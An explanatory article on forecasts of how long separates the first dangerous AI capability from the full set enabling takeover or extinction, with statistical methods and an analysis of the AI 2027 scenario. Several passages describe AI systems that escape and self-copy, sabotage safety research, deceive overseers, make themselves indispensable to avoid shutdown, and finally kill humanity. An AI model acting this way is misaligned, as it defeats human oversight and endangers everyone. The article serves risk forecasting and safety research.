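# Forecasts of the interval between the first dangerous AI capability and the full catastrophic combination

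## The interval and its two endpoints

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability. Forecasters call a level a milestone once they have defined it well enough to recognise when AI reaches it. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do roughly all the thinking work people do. But an AI catastrophe would draw on several abilities, and there is little reason to expect them all to arrive in the same month. For example, an AI system might be better at hacking than any professional and still be unable to keep a power station running.

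Because of that unevenness, there are two dates to forecast. The earlier is when the first dangerous capability arrives, meaning the first of the abilities considered that could let an AI system do or enable severe harm. The later is when the full combination arrives, meaning the set of abilities that together would suffice for an irreversible catastrophe, such as an AI takeover. The interval is the time between these two dates. Forecasts of it range from a few months to decades, depending on which abilities a forecaster counts and how fast they expect AI to improve.

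### Five capabilities

Most of the discussion concerns five capabilities. Coding means writing and repairing software. It does little direct harm, but AI systems are themselves software, and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that a system that writes better code might also write code to replicate itself. In research automation, AI systems also choose the research directions, run the experiments and interpret the results. A company could then produce several generations of stronger AI in the time its staff would take to examine one, and a flaw in an early generation could pass into the later ones.

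Cyber offense is the ability to break into computer systems and steal from, damage or control them. Grey and Segerie give the example of AI-generated malware that cripples a country's financial system or critical infrastructure. Criminals or states could use AI to do this. An AI system that had escaped its developer's control could use the same ability to get money and computing power. It could also use persuasion, including deceit and blackmail, to recruit human helpers and hide its activities. Robotics would let AI systems do physical work without such helpers, from repairing power lines to fighting a war.

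These capabilities are dangerous in different ways, which affects how the interval's endpoints are dated. Cyber offense can cause severe harm by itself. Coding and research automation are dangerous mainly because they bring the other abilities sooner. Robotics may contribute nothing to a first disaster and still be the last capability needed for an irreversible one.

### Milestones and takeoff

Headings as broad as "coding" are too vague to put a date on. Forecasters use narrower milestones, many of which appear in publications such as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The same group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. In order of difficulty, the milestones are:

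- Automated Coder (AC): an AI that can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's test is a choice: the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman coder (SC): the similar but somewhat stronger milestone used in *AI 2027*. It does any coding task its company's best engineer does, much faster and cheaper. In numbers, the company gains as much as if every programmer were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and came in 30 copies.
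- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): an AI that can fully automate AI research, making human researchers unnecessary to it. Besides coding, this takes research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers with no AI.
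- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Expert hacking and expert persuasion are cognitive tasks, so a TED-AI has both.
- Superintelligence (ASI): an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. One way to pin down "much better" is to require a lead over the best humans twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

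None of the five requires robots.

The tests for AC and SAR compare a company that has only AI with a company that has only people. They don't measure whether people would still add something if the company kept both. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, names three thresholds in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that capture these differences. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can make any progress without humans. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed progress up. On the AI Futures Project's test, AC is parity in coding, so human programmers may still be useful after it arrives.

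Takeoff is the period from the automation of coding or AI research to superintelligence. The idea is that AI systems that do research produce better AI systems, which then do research faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a SAR to reach TED-AI or superintelligence quickly for this reason. But improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need chips, which a larger AI workforce does not supply. If AI ability grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. If it grows more slowly, progress slows towards the rate at which companies can add computing power.

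Takeoff and the interval overlap but can start and end at different times, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other. The interval starts before takeoff if hacking ability becomes dangerous before AI automates coding. It ends before takeoff does if an AI weaker than ASI could overpower governments, and it may end after takeoff does if the catastrophe also requires factories and robots.

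### Choosing the start

Which ability comes first depends partly on how much harm counts as severe. Grey and Segerie distinguish local harms, such as a regional power cut, from catastrophic ones, which affect around a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. A forecaster who counts a regional power cut as severe will start the interval at a modest level of hacking ability, perhaps one that AI systems already have, while one who counts only catastrophic harms will start it when AI can disable infrastructure in many countries at once.

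The Automated Coder is another possible starting point for the interval. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the median forecast for it at mid-2028. Weak AGI is a third possible starting point. It is the less demanding of two definitions of general AI on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and an AI system meets it by passing a set of tests that do not involve robotics. In a 2026 snapshot the median forecast for weak AGI was September 2027, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The median for the stricter definition was November 2030, about three years later.

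The length of the interval depends on the starting point chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that the full combination arrives in January 2031. The interval is then two and a half years from Kokotajlo's AC date, three years and four months from weak AGI, and four years from a hacking ability that exists at the end of 2026. The danger is the same in all three cases, but an analyst can make the interval look more reassuring by choosing an earlier start.

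Revising the forecast for only one endpoint can mislead in the same way. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, concluded that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. AC requires less than SAR, so it should arrive no later. If the end stayed at January 2031, the interval from AC would grow to three years or more, which would look like good news. But the same forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. An interval is meaningful only if both endpoints reflect the same view of the world at the same time.

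Of these starting points, only serious hacking ability plainly fits the definition of a first dangerous capability. AC fits because the definition includes the word "enable", and AC speeds up the work that produces the other capabilities. Weak AGI is a stand-in, since passing tests does no harm. It is useful mainly because so many people (about 1,800 on Metaculus) have forecast it.

Another drawback of starting the interval at AC is that people may struggle to recognise it. The AI Futures Project first forecast AC's arrival by extrapolating METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the speedup that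 AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. Cotra thinks the threshold of adequacy in AI research could also pass unobserved, because no company would hand its research to AI systems when they could only just do it.

### Choosing the end

The narrower endpoint is when AI systems have enough cognitive ability, in planning, inventing, hacking and persuading, to overpower any government. TED-AI and ASI are the nearest milestones, but neither fits exactly. Very many copies of a TED-AI might be enough without any ASI, and an ASI might still fail if it had no access to money, weapons or machines.

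The wider choice of endpoint adds self-sufficiency, the ability of AI systems to maintain and expand their own chips, power and machines without people. In a January 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power plants and buildings and, once they could no longer make their software more efficient, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. Forecasts of self-sufficiency differ enormously. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra considers it nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

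The right endpoint depends on the catastrophe. AI systems that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so they could cause extinction and keep running only if they had the wider set of capabilities, including self-sufficiency. A takeover may not require the wider set, because Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could gain robust control of the world while people still did key physical work for them. She still prefers to forecast self-sufficiency because she finds "takeover" too confusing a notion to put a date on. That is a good reason for a forecaster but a poor one for someone deciding when safeguards must be ready, since people could lose control before AI systems become self-sufficient. Cotra herself warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency.

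Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND described one version of the full combination in Scientific American in May 2025. His team judged, from studying scenarios, that an AI could wipe out humanity only if it met four requirements: it would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and carry on without human support. The first is a motive, so only the other three are capabilities in the sense used here. The requirements for loss of control look different. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific assessment, lists evading oversight and executing long-term plans among them.

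There is no agreed list of the capabilities that make up the full combination, and those on any list can partly replace one another. Cotra notes that AI systems might reach self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need. Strong persuasion would then make up for weak robotics, and a forecaster who assumed that capable robots were necessary would put the end of the interval too late.

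Having an ability also differs from being in a position to use it. AI might be capable of running a power grid years before anyone let it do so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of the field, separates technical capability from deployment and from the transformation of society, and shows how far apart the resulting dates can be. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Cotra reports that among people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining.

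Mowshowitz lists several events that people confuse when they talk about AI timelines, including visible takeover, the death of everyone, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. For anyone hoping to repair mistakes, the relevant endpoint may be the point of no return, which could pass unnoticed well before AI systems were visibly in charge.

### Why the length matters

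Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic from existential risk by whether humanity can recover. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, so learning from failure afterward is impossible by definition. During the interval, learning is still possible. An AI system that can hack but cannot survive without people might do terrible damage, and its developers could then study what went wrong and build the next system differently. Grey and Segerie consider both a long period of potential catastrophes and a sudden emergence of existential risk with little before it.

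A correction cycle is the time it takes to notice a failure, understand it, repair it and put the repair into use. A correction chance is one complete correction cycle that ends before the full combination exists. If a cycle took nine months, an interval of six months would contain no correction chances, and an interval of two and a half years would have room for three. These counts are upper limits, because a failure has to occur and be noticed before anyone can learn from it, and the repair has to work on the stronger systems that follow. Whether repairs will work on those systems is central to the argument over whether humanity gets only one critical try.

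### What forecasters publish

Hardly anyone forecasts the interval itself. Most published figures are dates for single milestones, such as AC or weak AGI, while others give the length of takeoff. Some forecasts measure the time from the present to a disaster. For example, Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Calculating the interval from that forecast also requires deciding when the first dangerous capability arrived.

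The closest thing to a direct forecast is a Metaculus question about the number of months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI. In the 2026 snapshot, the median forecast from 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 8.45 to 117 months. The question's endpoints are an imperfect match for this interval, because serious hacking ability may come before weak AGI, and an irreversible catastrophe may require less than superintelligence, or may also require robots.

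Sarma and colleagues call the field's forecasting infrastructure immature, partly because so few of its forecasts can be checked against outcomes yet. They recommend more forecasting of intermediate milestones. Until someone asks forecasters about the interval directly, an estimate has to combine separate forecasts of individual capabilities. The interval starts when the first dangerous capability arrives and ends when the last one needed for the full combination does.

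## How to calculate an interval from separate forecasts

Once the individual capabilities have dates, the interval is a single subtraction:

G = max(Tᵢ) − min(Tᵢ)

Tᵢ is the date on which capability i arrives. With five capabilities on the list, i runs from 1 to 5. The interval starts on the earliest date, min(Tᵢ), and ends on the latest, max(Tᵢ), so its length is G = max(Tᵢ) − min(Tᵢ).

Suppose serious hacking ability arrives in 2026, automated coding in 2027, automated research in 2028, expert persuasion in 2029 and capable robots in 2038. G is then 2038 − 2026, or 12 years. The three dates in between don't affect it.

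The minimum in the formula should cover only the abilities that are dangerous by themselves. If capable robots came first but could do no severe harm without the other abilities, their arrival would not start the interval. When one ability can substitute for another, only the earlier of their two dates counts. If persuasion can make up for missing robots, the end in the example would move from 2038 to 2029, and the interval would shrink from 12 years to three.

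The dates are uncertain, so each Tᵢ is a probability distribution. The right procedure is to calculate G for each possible future, and only then take the median or mean of the results.

### Why subtracting medians misleads

A median date is the date by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. Forecasters publish medians more than anything else, and it is tempting to subtract one from another. Here is an invented case with three equally likely worlds:

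| World | First dangerous capability | Full combination | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| B | 2029 | 2045 | 16 years |
| C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Median | 2029 | 2041 | 1 year |
| Mean | 2032 | 2038 | 6 years |

The median dates are 12 years apart, but the median interval is one year. The 12 years run from the start in world B to the end in world C, and no world has a 12-year interval. The mean dates are six years apart, which does match the mean interval, but six years doesn't describe any of the three worlds well either.

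Separate forecasts of the start and the end are not enough to calculate the interval, because they don't specify which start goes with which end. If worlds B and C swap end dates, for example, 2029 goes with 2041 and 2040 goes with 2045. Both columns still contain the same years and have the same medians, but the intervals are now 1, 12 and 5 years, with a median of 5.

Subtracting medians can also make the interval look too short. If three intervals run from 2027 to 2037, 2030 to 2031, and 2031 to 2041, the median start and median end are seven years apart, but the median interval is ten years.

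*Are Metaculus AI timelines inconsistent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, subtracted an older Metaculus median for weak AGI from the median for a stricter definition of AGI and got about 57 months. Metaculus forecasters who were asked directly about the time from weak AGI to superintelligence gave a median of about 26 months, although superintelligence should, if anything, come later than AGI under the stricter definition. Readers suggested that different people had answered the different questions, or that some had let their forecasts go out of date. One reader pointed out that the mismatch could arise even if the same people answered all three questions and each person's answers were consistent.

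The same problem arises if the three worlds are instead three forecasters. The median forecaster for the start may not be the median forecaster for the end, so the difference between the group's medians may not match any forecaster's interval. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts took the median across respondents, whereas earlier analysts had averaged their probabilities. AI Impacts was unsure which method was better, but neither fixes this problem, because both combine the answers to one question at a time. It's better to calculate each person's interval first and then combine the intervals.

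With a computer model, the equivalent is to calculate the interval within each run. Brendan Halstead did this for the August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues, starting from simulated futures that each had an AC date and a TED-AI date. The model left out the possibility that AI would speed up chip production, so Halstead randomly drew a maximum interval for each run (two years, five years, ten years or no limit, all equally likely) and moved the TED-AI date earlier in runs that exceeded it. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, Halstead also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Each TED-AI date stayed paired with the AC date from the same run, so the intervals remained meaningful.

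Subtracting medians is safe in one situation, when the first dangerous capability has already arrived. Its date is then a fixed number, so the median interval is the median date for the full catastrophic combination minus that number. Anyone who thinks AI systems already have a dangerous level of hacking ability needs only a forecast of when the full combination will arrive.

### Five waiting times

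A second invented example shows what typically makes up an interval. Suppose five capabilities have not yet arrived, and each has an exponential waiting time with a mean of four years. "Exponential" means that the chance of arrival in the next month is the same however long the wait has already been. Suppose also that the waits are independent, so the arrival of one capability does not change the chances of the others arriving.

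With five capabilities pending, arrivals come five times as often as they would with one, so the first takes 4/5 of a year on average. The interval starts at that first arrival. Four capabilities are then pending, so the next arrival takes another 4/4 = 1 year on average. The remaining expected gaps are 4/3 = 1.33 years, 4/2 = 2 years and 4/1 = 4 years. These four gaps add up to an expected interval of 8.33 years. In general, the expected interval for n capabilities with a mean wait of m years each is m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). Vellaisamy and Zeleke (2016) give a short proof in *Exponential Order Statistics, the Basel problem and Combinatorial Identities*.

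The wait for the last capability makes up nearly half of the expected interval, because only one capability is left to arrive. This is true even though all the capabilities in the example are equally hard. Henze (2026), in *The location of the largest exponential spacing and Euler's generalized pentagonal numbers*, calculates how often the final gap is the longest. Henze's formula gives 55% for the four gaps here, and about 52% when there are many arrivals.

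The calculated interval also depends on how many capabilities the forecaster lists. If a forecaster split the five capabilities into ten, each still with a four-year mean wait, the expected interval would grow to 11.3 years, because the earliest of ten dates tends to be earlier than the earliest of five and the latest tends to be later. Two forecasters could therefore agree about the speed of AI progress and still calculate different intervals because one of them divides the capabilities more finely.

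The calculation so far ignores the main reason people expect a short interval, which is that some capabilities speed up the arrival of the rest. Suppose that everything after the second arrival goes five times faster, perhaps because AI systems have begun to automate research. The table compares this with a case in which the speedup fails to reach the last capability:

| Expected gap, in years | No speedup | Everything after the second arrival five times faster | The same, except for the last capability |
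| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First to second arrival | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second to third | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Third to fourth | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fourth to fifth | 4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Whole interval | 8.33 | about 2.5 | about 5.7 |

A fivefold speedup cuts the interval by 70% if it applies to all the remaining capabilities, but by only 32% if it doesn't apply to the last one. In the second case, a fiftyfold speedup would not shorten the interval much more, because the first and last gaps would still take five years together.

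The table exempts whichever capability comes last from the speedup. It may be more realistic to assume that one particular capability, such as robotics, always develops at its old pace. That capability could then arrive early by luck, and the expected interval is about 4.1 years. If the five capabilities are not equally hard, *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables* (2013) gives a formula for unequal waits. It averages the expected interval over every order in which the events could occur, weighted by the probability of each order. If one capability has a mean wait of 12 years and the others keep mean waits of four years, the expected interval without any speedup rises from 8.33 to 13.8 years. The forecast for the slowest capability therefore deserves most of the attention.

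### Shared causes

Independence is the least believable assumption in the example. All five capabilities depend on the same chips, the same investment and largely the same research, so whatever delays one usually delays the others. We can write each date as Tᵢ = C + Dᵢ, where C is a delay that all the capabilities share and Dᵢ is the part specific to capability i. The interval is the latest date minus the earliest, so C cancels. A two-year halt to all AI development before the first arrival would push every date back by two years and leave the interval unchanged.

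Forecasters often move both milestones earlier by similar amounts, so they expect the catastrophe sooner but hardly change the interval. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

A shared cause that changes the pace of progress also changes the interval, unlike one that delays every capability by the same amount. If a chip shortage doubled every waiting time in the five-capability example, the expected interval would also double, to 16.7 years.

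Ignoring shared causes can make the calculated interval too long. For example, a forecaster might expect two capabilities in the same year on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of five years for each. If the dates are independent and follow bell curves, the expected gap between them is 5.6 years. If their correlation is 0.9, meaning that they nearly always come early together or late together, the expected gap is 1.8 years. The forecast for each capability is the same in both cases. The standard deviation of the difference between the dates is σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of each date and ρ is the correlation. A forecaster who treats the dates as independent will therefore calculate a long interval merely because they are very unsure when powerful AI will come.

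### Capabilities that may never arrive

Some forecasters, such as Timothy B. Lee on self-sufficiency, think that part of the full combination may never exist. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the interval is two years and a 10% chance that it never ends. The median is two years and the mean is infinite. An analyst who wants a finite mean might replace "never" with 100 years, which gives 11.8 years, or with 1,000 years, which gives 101.8. Both means depend mostly on the number chosen to replace "never". That choice does not affect the median unless "never" has a probability above one half, in which case the median is also "never".

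Very late dates have a milder version of the same effect. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for AC:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 90% date is more than 40 years after the median, while the 10% date is less than three years before it. The latest tenth of outcomes adds at least four years to Lifland's mean, compared with a forecast that put those outcomes on the median date. A few very long intervals can raise a mean interval in the same way, which makes it the wrong number for deciding how soon safeguards must be ready. The chance that the interval will last decades doesn't help people if it turns out to be a year.

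### What an early start reveals

An overall forecast of the interval averages over every possible date for the first capability, so the expected interval may change if that capability arrives early. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast, with a mean wait of two years for each of five capabilities, or slow, with a mean wait of eight years for each. The expected interval is 4.2 years in the fast case and 16.7 years in the slow case, or 10.4 years overall. If the first capability arrives within six months, the probability of the fast case rises to 73% and the expected interval falls to 7.6 years.

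But an early start can also make the interval longer than the overall forecast. If hacking turns out to be easier than expected for reasons that don't apply to robotics, the start date moves earlier while the end date stays the same. Whether an early start shortens or lengthens the interval on balance depends on how much the capabilities have in common. In the AI Futures Project's model, early milestones tend to go with fast takeoffs.

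Lifland and colleagues made a conditional forecast of this kind in November 2026. From a report by METR, they estimated that AI systems' contributions to research were making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. They kept only the simulated runs that matched it, and the median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the speedup grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of those they had first kept. If the start date of an interval comes from the filtered runs, the end date must come from them too.

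### Checking a quoted interval

Before relying on a quoted interval, readers need to know where it starts and ends, what conditions it assumes, and whether it is a median, a mean or the length of a single scenario.

Both endpoints should come from the same forecaster, using the same method. In January 2026, Lifland's personal median was about a year and a half later than the model's for AC and about a year and a half earlier for TED-AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's interval was therefore about three years shorter than the model's. Combining the model's AC date with Lifland's TED-AI date would have given an interval about a year and a half shorter than the model's and a year and a half longer than Lifland's. Surveys add another problem. Sarma and colleagues note that the framing of a question can shift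 the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, so a difference between two survey dates might be due entirely to framing.

The interval may also be an assumption rather than a result. In April 2025, Lifland had a median of 2030 for SC and added a year to get the median for TED-AI, so subtracting one date from the other only recovers the added year.

The most important condition is usually whether anyone deliberately slows AI development. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied an allowance for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. Lifland and colleagues now forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The assumption about slowdowns matters more for the interval than for a single date, because the first dangerous capability could itself cause a slowdown. If governments restricted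 AI training after a severe cyberattack, the restriction would fall inside the interval and lengthen it. A full-speed forecast leaves out that possibility. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions because policymakers need to know how the dates would change under different policies.

Forecasts often include several kinds of date, and it matters which one is used. The AI Futures Project distinguishes the most likely year, the median date, and the date its model produces when every input has its median value. The last two can differ considerably. Several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with the new model's date from median inputs, so part of the delay they reported came from the change of statistic. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's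 was 2031. The scenario depicts one of many possible futures, so an interval taken from it may be shorter or longer than the median interval across all the futures that Kokotajlo and colleagues considered possible.

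## How scenario forecasts space out the capabilities

A scenario forecast is a dated story about the future. Forecasters start from the present and repeatedly ask what would happen next until they reach an ending. They give each capability one date instead of a probability distribution, so readers can count the months between two events.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is the best-known example. It draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations) and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its successive AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, which the authors found more plausible, OpenBrain keeps using an AI system that seems to be working against it, and a later system kills almost everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain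 switches to a safer design and humans stay in control.

### The dates in *AI 2027*

These are the main dates in the race ending. Each speedup is how much faster the company does algorithmic research, the search for better ways to train and run AI, than it would without AI help.

| Date in the story | Coding and research | Other abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is very useful for AI research | It is a good hacker and could give terrorists substantial help in designing bioweapons |
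| Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal speed | It matches a top professional team on hacking tasks that take the team four hours |
| January–February 2027 | Agent-2 triples the speed | It could escape, copy itself and evade detection, and it hacks almost as well as the best humans |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder (SC); 4 times normal speed | |
| June–July 2027 | 10 times normal speed | A cheaper public version could guide amateurs in designing a bioweapon |
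| August–September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher (SAR); 50 times normal speed | Its hacking is superhuman |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 is vastly better than the best human AI researcher | It is better at office politics than any group of humans |
| December 2027 | Superintelligence | It begins to steer senior officials |
| End of 2028 | | Factories under AI direction make a million robots a month |
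| Mid-2030 | | AI kills almost all humans |

Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast shrinking gaps between research milestones: five months from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, three for the next step, and one for the last. They estimated how long each step would take human researchers alone, then shortened that estimate to account for the AI systems' help.

In AI 2027, hacking becomes dangerous well before AI automates coding. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast in a footnote that AI will score 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, in early 2026. By February 2027, Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best human hackers, but the number of copies matters more than the skill of any one of them, because thousands can search for weaknesses at once, faster than defenders can respond.

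In AI 2027, persuasion comes late, and the plot needs little of it. Its authors weren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it wanted, so Agent-5 wins people over by ordinary lobbying and by giving better advice than anyone else. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, because the officials overseeing it already want to believe it is safe, with China only a few months behind. If they are right, a forecast that ends the interval only when AI reaches superhuman persuasion will put the end too late.

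In the scenario, robotics is the only one of the five capabilities still missing in December 2027. During 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive most regulations. At first, human workers build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories' output goes into making more factories and robots.

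### Nine months or three years

The story contains a short interval and a long one, depending on whether the full combination includes physical independence:

| Start of the interval | To superintelligence (December 2027) | To the killing of humans (mid-2030) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking on a par with a top team (early 2026) | nearly 2 years | about 4 years 4 months |
| Ability to escape and self-copy (January 2027) | 11 months | about 3 years 5 months |
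| Superhuman coder (March 2027) | 9 months | about 3 years 3 months |

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, why a superintelligence would wait more than two years before killing everyone. Lifland answered that the AI systems lose almost nothing by waiting. The main danger to them is that people might take back control, and by then they judge that very unlikely. So they wait until they are extremely confident that they are self-sufficient.

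Lifland also said the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing and didn't feel strongly about it. In the story, the AI systems might well be self-sufficient some time before they act. By late 2029, most people have no real work left to do, and everyone knows the AI systems could overpower them. The three-year figure is therefore a loose guess at how long the AI systems take to become self-sufficient, plus a safety margin of unknown size.

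Lifland puts the point of no return much earlier, at the end of 2027, before the robots arrive. Agent-5 could perhaps stage a coup then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it chooses to make itself indispensable instead. Companies and governments then build the robot economy for it. In this scenario, Agent-5's dependence on human labor delays extinction by more than two years but doesn't give people another chance to prevent it.

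The story includes one attempt at correction. In September 2027, tests show that Agent-4 does better on some safety research when engineers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its intelligence to sabotage the work. Other tools suggest that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover. The safety team asks the company to suspend it. After a leak to the press and a public outcry, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, with some retraining and revised rules. The warning signs disappear, but the problem remains. The point of no return comes only about three months after the first evidence, and the developers spend part of that time arguing about whether the evidence is conclusive.

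### What one path can establish

A detailed scenario can show that a particular spacing is at least coherent. If Kokotajlo and colleagues had been unable to describe how an AI system could go from superhuman coding to controlling a government in nine months, that would have been evidence against so short an interval. They did hit a similar obstacle with the slowdown ending. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried for some time to write a good ending in which two or three months were not enough to make AI safe. They couldn't find one with realistic geopolitics, because the United States would have lost its lead over China during a longer pause. That failure suggests an interval of months is dangerous even if people notice the problem in time.

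A scenario can't show how likely its spacing is. The authors thought that the change they placed in 2027, from AI that can do most of a research engineer's job to AI that beats all humans at everything, could plausibly go about five times faster or slower. For a one-year change, that means anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder (AC) to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance of roughly ten years or more. The scenario takes nine months, less than half that median, although it starts from a slightly stronger coder.

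A scenario that always follows the most likely next step is not a typical future, because it leaves out surprises that are likely to happen eventually. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. Such a scenario would never include it, yet it has a two-in-three chance of happening within three years. A war over Taiwan could be such an event, and it might add years to the interval. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

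The dates in a long story are also hard to change. Kokotajlo's median was close to 2027 when the writing began in early 2024, but it had moved later by publication. The group's takeoff forecast influenced the order and spacing of the milestones, but making takeoff twice as slow would have meant rewriting much of the text, so the group made few changes of that kind. The nine months therefore deserve less confidence than a calculated result would.

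### Grading the scenario, and stretching it

People can check precise dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened. It gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and the overall pace was about 0.65.

The predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had AI systems scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizon for coding tasks kept pace with a typical run of the forecasters' April 2025 model. AI's contribution to research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of it for early 2025.

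The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, while averaging by category gives the lower figure. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure because they are most uncertain about how much ability a given amount of computing power will produce. By August 2026, with more data, Lifland and colleagues had raised the grade to 70–90%.

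A slower pace moves the dates and lengthens the interval by the same proportion. Dividing the scenario's intervals by each grade gives:

| Pace | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | Superhuman coder to the killing of humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 9 months | 3 years 3 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 3 years 7 months |
| 70% | 13 months | 4 years 8 months |
| 65% | 14 months | 5 years |

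Even the lowest grade adds only five months to the shorter interval, an error that matters much less than the fivefold uncertainty the authors admitted from the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo did a similar calculation for the whole takeoff, which fills most of 2027 in the story. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then accounted for companies no longer being able to add computing power and staff as quickly as before. This moved the start to mid-2028 and the end to mid-2030, lengthening the takeoff from about a year and a half to two years. The end moved further than the start because the effect of slower growth in computing power builds up over time.

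The grades are weak evidence about the longer interval. They cover benchmarks, revenue, computing power and similar measures up to the middle of 2026, but the robot factories in the scenario don't appear until 2028. The five-year figure depends on the untested assumption that factory building will fall behind by the same proportion as software benchmarks did.

A single grade for the whole scenario also hides differences in pace between capabilities, and those differences determine the interval. If hacking reaches its early-2026 level on schedule while everything else runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, superintelligence slips from December 2027 to about December 2028, and the interval between the two grows from 22 months to 34. Slowing everything to 75%, hacking included, would give an interval of only 29 months. Hacking may have kept up with the scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo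 judged AI very strong at helping human hackers, though they were unsure how well it could hack alone.

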